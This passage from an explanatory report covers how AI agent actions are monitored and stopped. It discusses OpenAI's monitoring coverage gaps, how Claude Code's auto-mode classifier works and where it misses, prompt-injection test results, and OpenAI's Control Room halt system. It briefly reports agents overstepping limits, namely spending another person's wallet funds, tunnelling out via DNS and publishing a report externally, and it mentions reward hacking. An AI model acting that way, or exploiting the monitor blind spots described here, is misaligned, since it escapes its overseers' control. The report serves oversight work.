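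The company saves 79 hours a day but misses about one more harmful action. It can't avoid such misses, because the second model checks only the actions the first one flagged and will wrongly dismiss some harmful ones. The saving also depends on the second model judging more accurately than the first. If both mistake the same harmless commands for harmful ones, the second will confirm many of the false alarms.

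Judging whole trajectories is another way to reduce the number of alarms. If each task takes 50 actions, the company has 2,000 trajectories a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate per trajectory gives only about 20 false alarms a day. But a reviewer has to read 50 steps for each alarm, and a verdict on a finished trajectory comes too late to stop any of the actions. A monitor that judges the history so far before every action could intervene in time, but it would again have to make 100,000 judgements a day.

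Test results can make the false-alarm problem look smaller than it is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models checked agents' logs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. The best result was a catch rate of about 98%, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Two in five alarms were therefore real, compared with one in a hundred in the example above. That share depends on how common misbehaviour is in the logs, so it would be far lower for the same auditors where only one action in 10,000 is harmful.

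### What developers publish about their own monitoring

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers use internally, and that developers often build them from their own models. They want independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test whether the monitors cover every setting, would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and deserve trust.

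Coverage is the easiest of these to measure. In July and August 2026, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks, with access to internal code and the monitor's instructions. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe the exercise, which dealt with the system as it stood on 21 July. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports their estimates:

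- Between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring.
- For internal Codex agents, the share was 99.2%.
- From May to July, about 10% of that eligible Codex traffic went unwatched, because the monitor skipped the points at which an agent condensed its context to make room for more work.

OpenAI's staff noticed the skipped traffic before the review and fixed the problem during it. When the review began, the monitor also didn't cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts.

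These gaps lower the share of harm that even a good monitor detects. If a monitor checks only 75% to 94% of traffic and detects 95% of the harm in that traffic, it detects 71% to 89% of all harm, assuming harm is equally common in unchecked traffic. Harm may be more common there, since training can reward a model for getting past obstacles.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring after the event, tests of that monitoring, classifiers that block actions, and important limitations. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models'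 abilities were limited.

The review was fairly light. Its three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the monitoring system itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusion changed. Outsiders can't check the reviewers' judgement without the withheld examples. But the material Anthropic kept from the public lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring, so customers should be cautious about relying on a developer's public description.

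Better monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web. A small company that runs agents on someone else's model may not be willing to pay for that.

### Approval by habit

Many products leave the judgement to the user. Command-line agents tend to ask before editing files or running commands, and browser agents before logging in or making payments. Each prompt covers a single call, so it has the same weakness as an automated check on one call. The shop's owner would see a request to send the project to the contractor and approve it.

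People also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

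Anthropic tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

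The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a live customer database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Neither effect seems likely to explain the whole gap. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

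### Claude Code's auto mode

That classifier is part of auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which handles a tool call as follows:

1. If the tool can't change anything, as when it reads a file or searches text, the call goes ahead. So does a call that matches a narrow rule the user has set.
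2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else, including terminal commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. A fast model answers only whether to block the call, and leans towards blocking.
4. If it answers yes, the model looks again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still objects, the harness blocks the call and gives Claude the reason, and Claude looks for a safer way.

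The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. This would have mattered when the OpenAI model spent money from someone else's wallet after reasoning that the funds were effectively abandoned. The classifier doesn't read tool results either, so text from hostile web pages doesn't reach it that way. A separate detector scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent.

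Hiding the results can deprive the classifier of information it may need. In the shop example, the classifier could see the command that copied the customer records. If a colleague had instead put the file in the folder months earlier, only the result of a call that listed or opened the folder's files would show that it was there. The classifier would see only a user's request and an email that matched it.

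Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the example with 100,000 actions a day, these rates would mean about 8,500 false alarms after the fast check and 400 after both stages, with eight of the 10 harmful actions caught. That is still around 50 false alarms for each harmful action caught. They do less damage here because they go back to the agent, which usually finds another route, and nobody has to read them. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

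In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same confusion about authorisation that appeared in the skill tests therefore also affects the monitor.

Handing work to another agent creates a similar problem. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, but those instructions look like a user's request to a monitor. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when Claude delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked. The classifier runs again to check the second agent's actions before the results come back.

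Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic have since attacked auto mode. Apollo Research found attacks that worked, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, which cut its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models, and none succeeded against the three current Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude without such safeguards, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test could show little about what auto mode adds.

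The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewing model stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

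In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too. But the published measurements are for Claude Code, and ToolSafe's results suggest that a guard's performance in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Even for code, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

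### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Blocking a single call is the mildest response, but the agent may keep trying. Auto mode therefore stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the process. After a single false alarm, the agent only has to retry, while an agent that keeps pursuing a blocked goal soon reaches the limit.

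For jobs on its research computers, OpenAI has built a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
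3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission and may not detect the change immediately. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again. This is safer than allowing requests through, but a fault in one system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

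The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the agent, and reaching that decision can take much longer. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A faster switch would have removed very little of that delay.

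OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without internet access, and if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, without waiting for a human decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop suits this case because a connection from a closed network is rare and easy to recognise. It would work badly for an agent that browses the web all day, because a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt people's work about once in every hundred actions.

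Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and OpenAI's public services have their own ways of shutting a model down. Companies that build on other suppliers' models need their own controls, but some may not have them. For example, the AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop a run of HubSpot's Breeze agents.

Stopping a model's output does not undo the agent's earlier actions. A script that the agent started in the terminal can keep running, and an access key it created still works, so someone has to end the script and revoke the key separately. They can then restore files from backups, if they can tell from the logs which ones the agent changed.

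Within minutes of an alarm, the shop's owner could remove the customer records from the project folder and revoke the agent's access to the mailbox. But the archive would already be in the contractor's inbox, and the owner could only ask the contractor to delete it.
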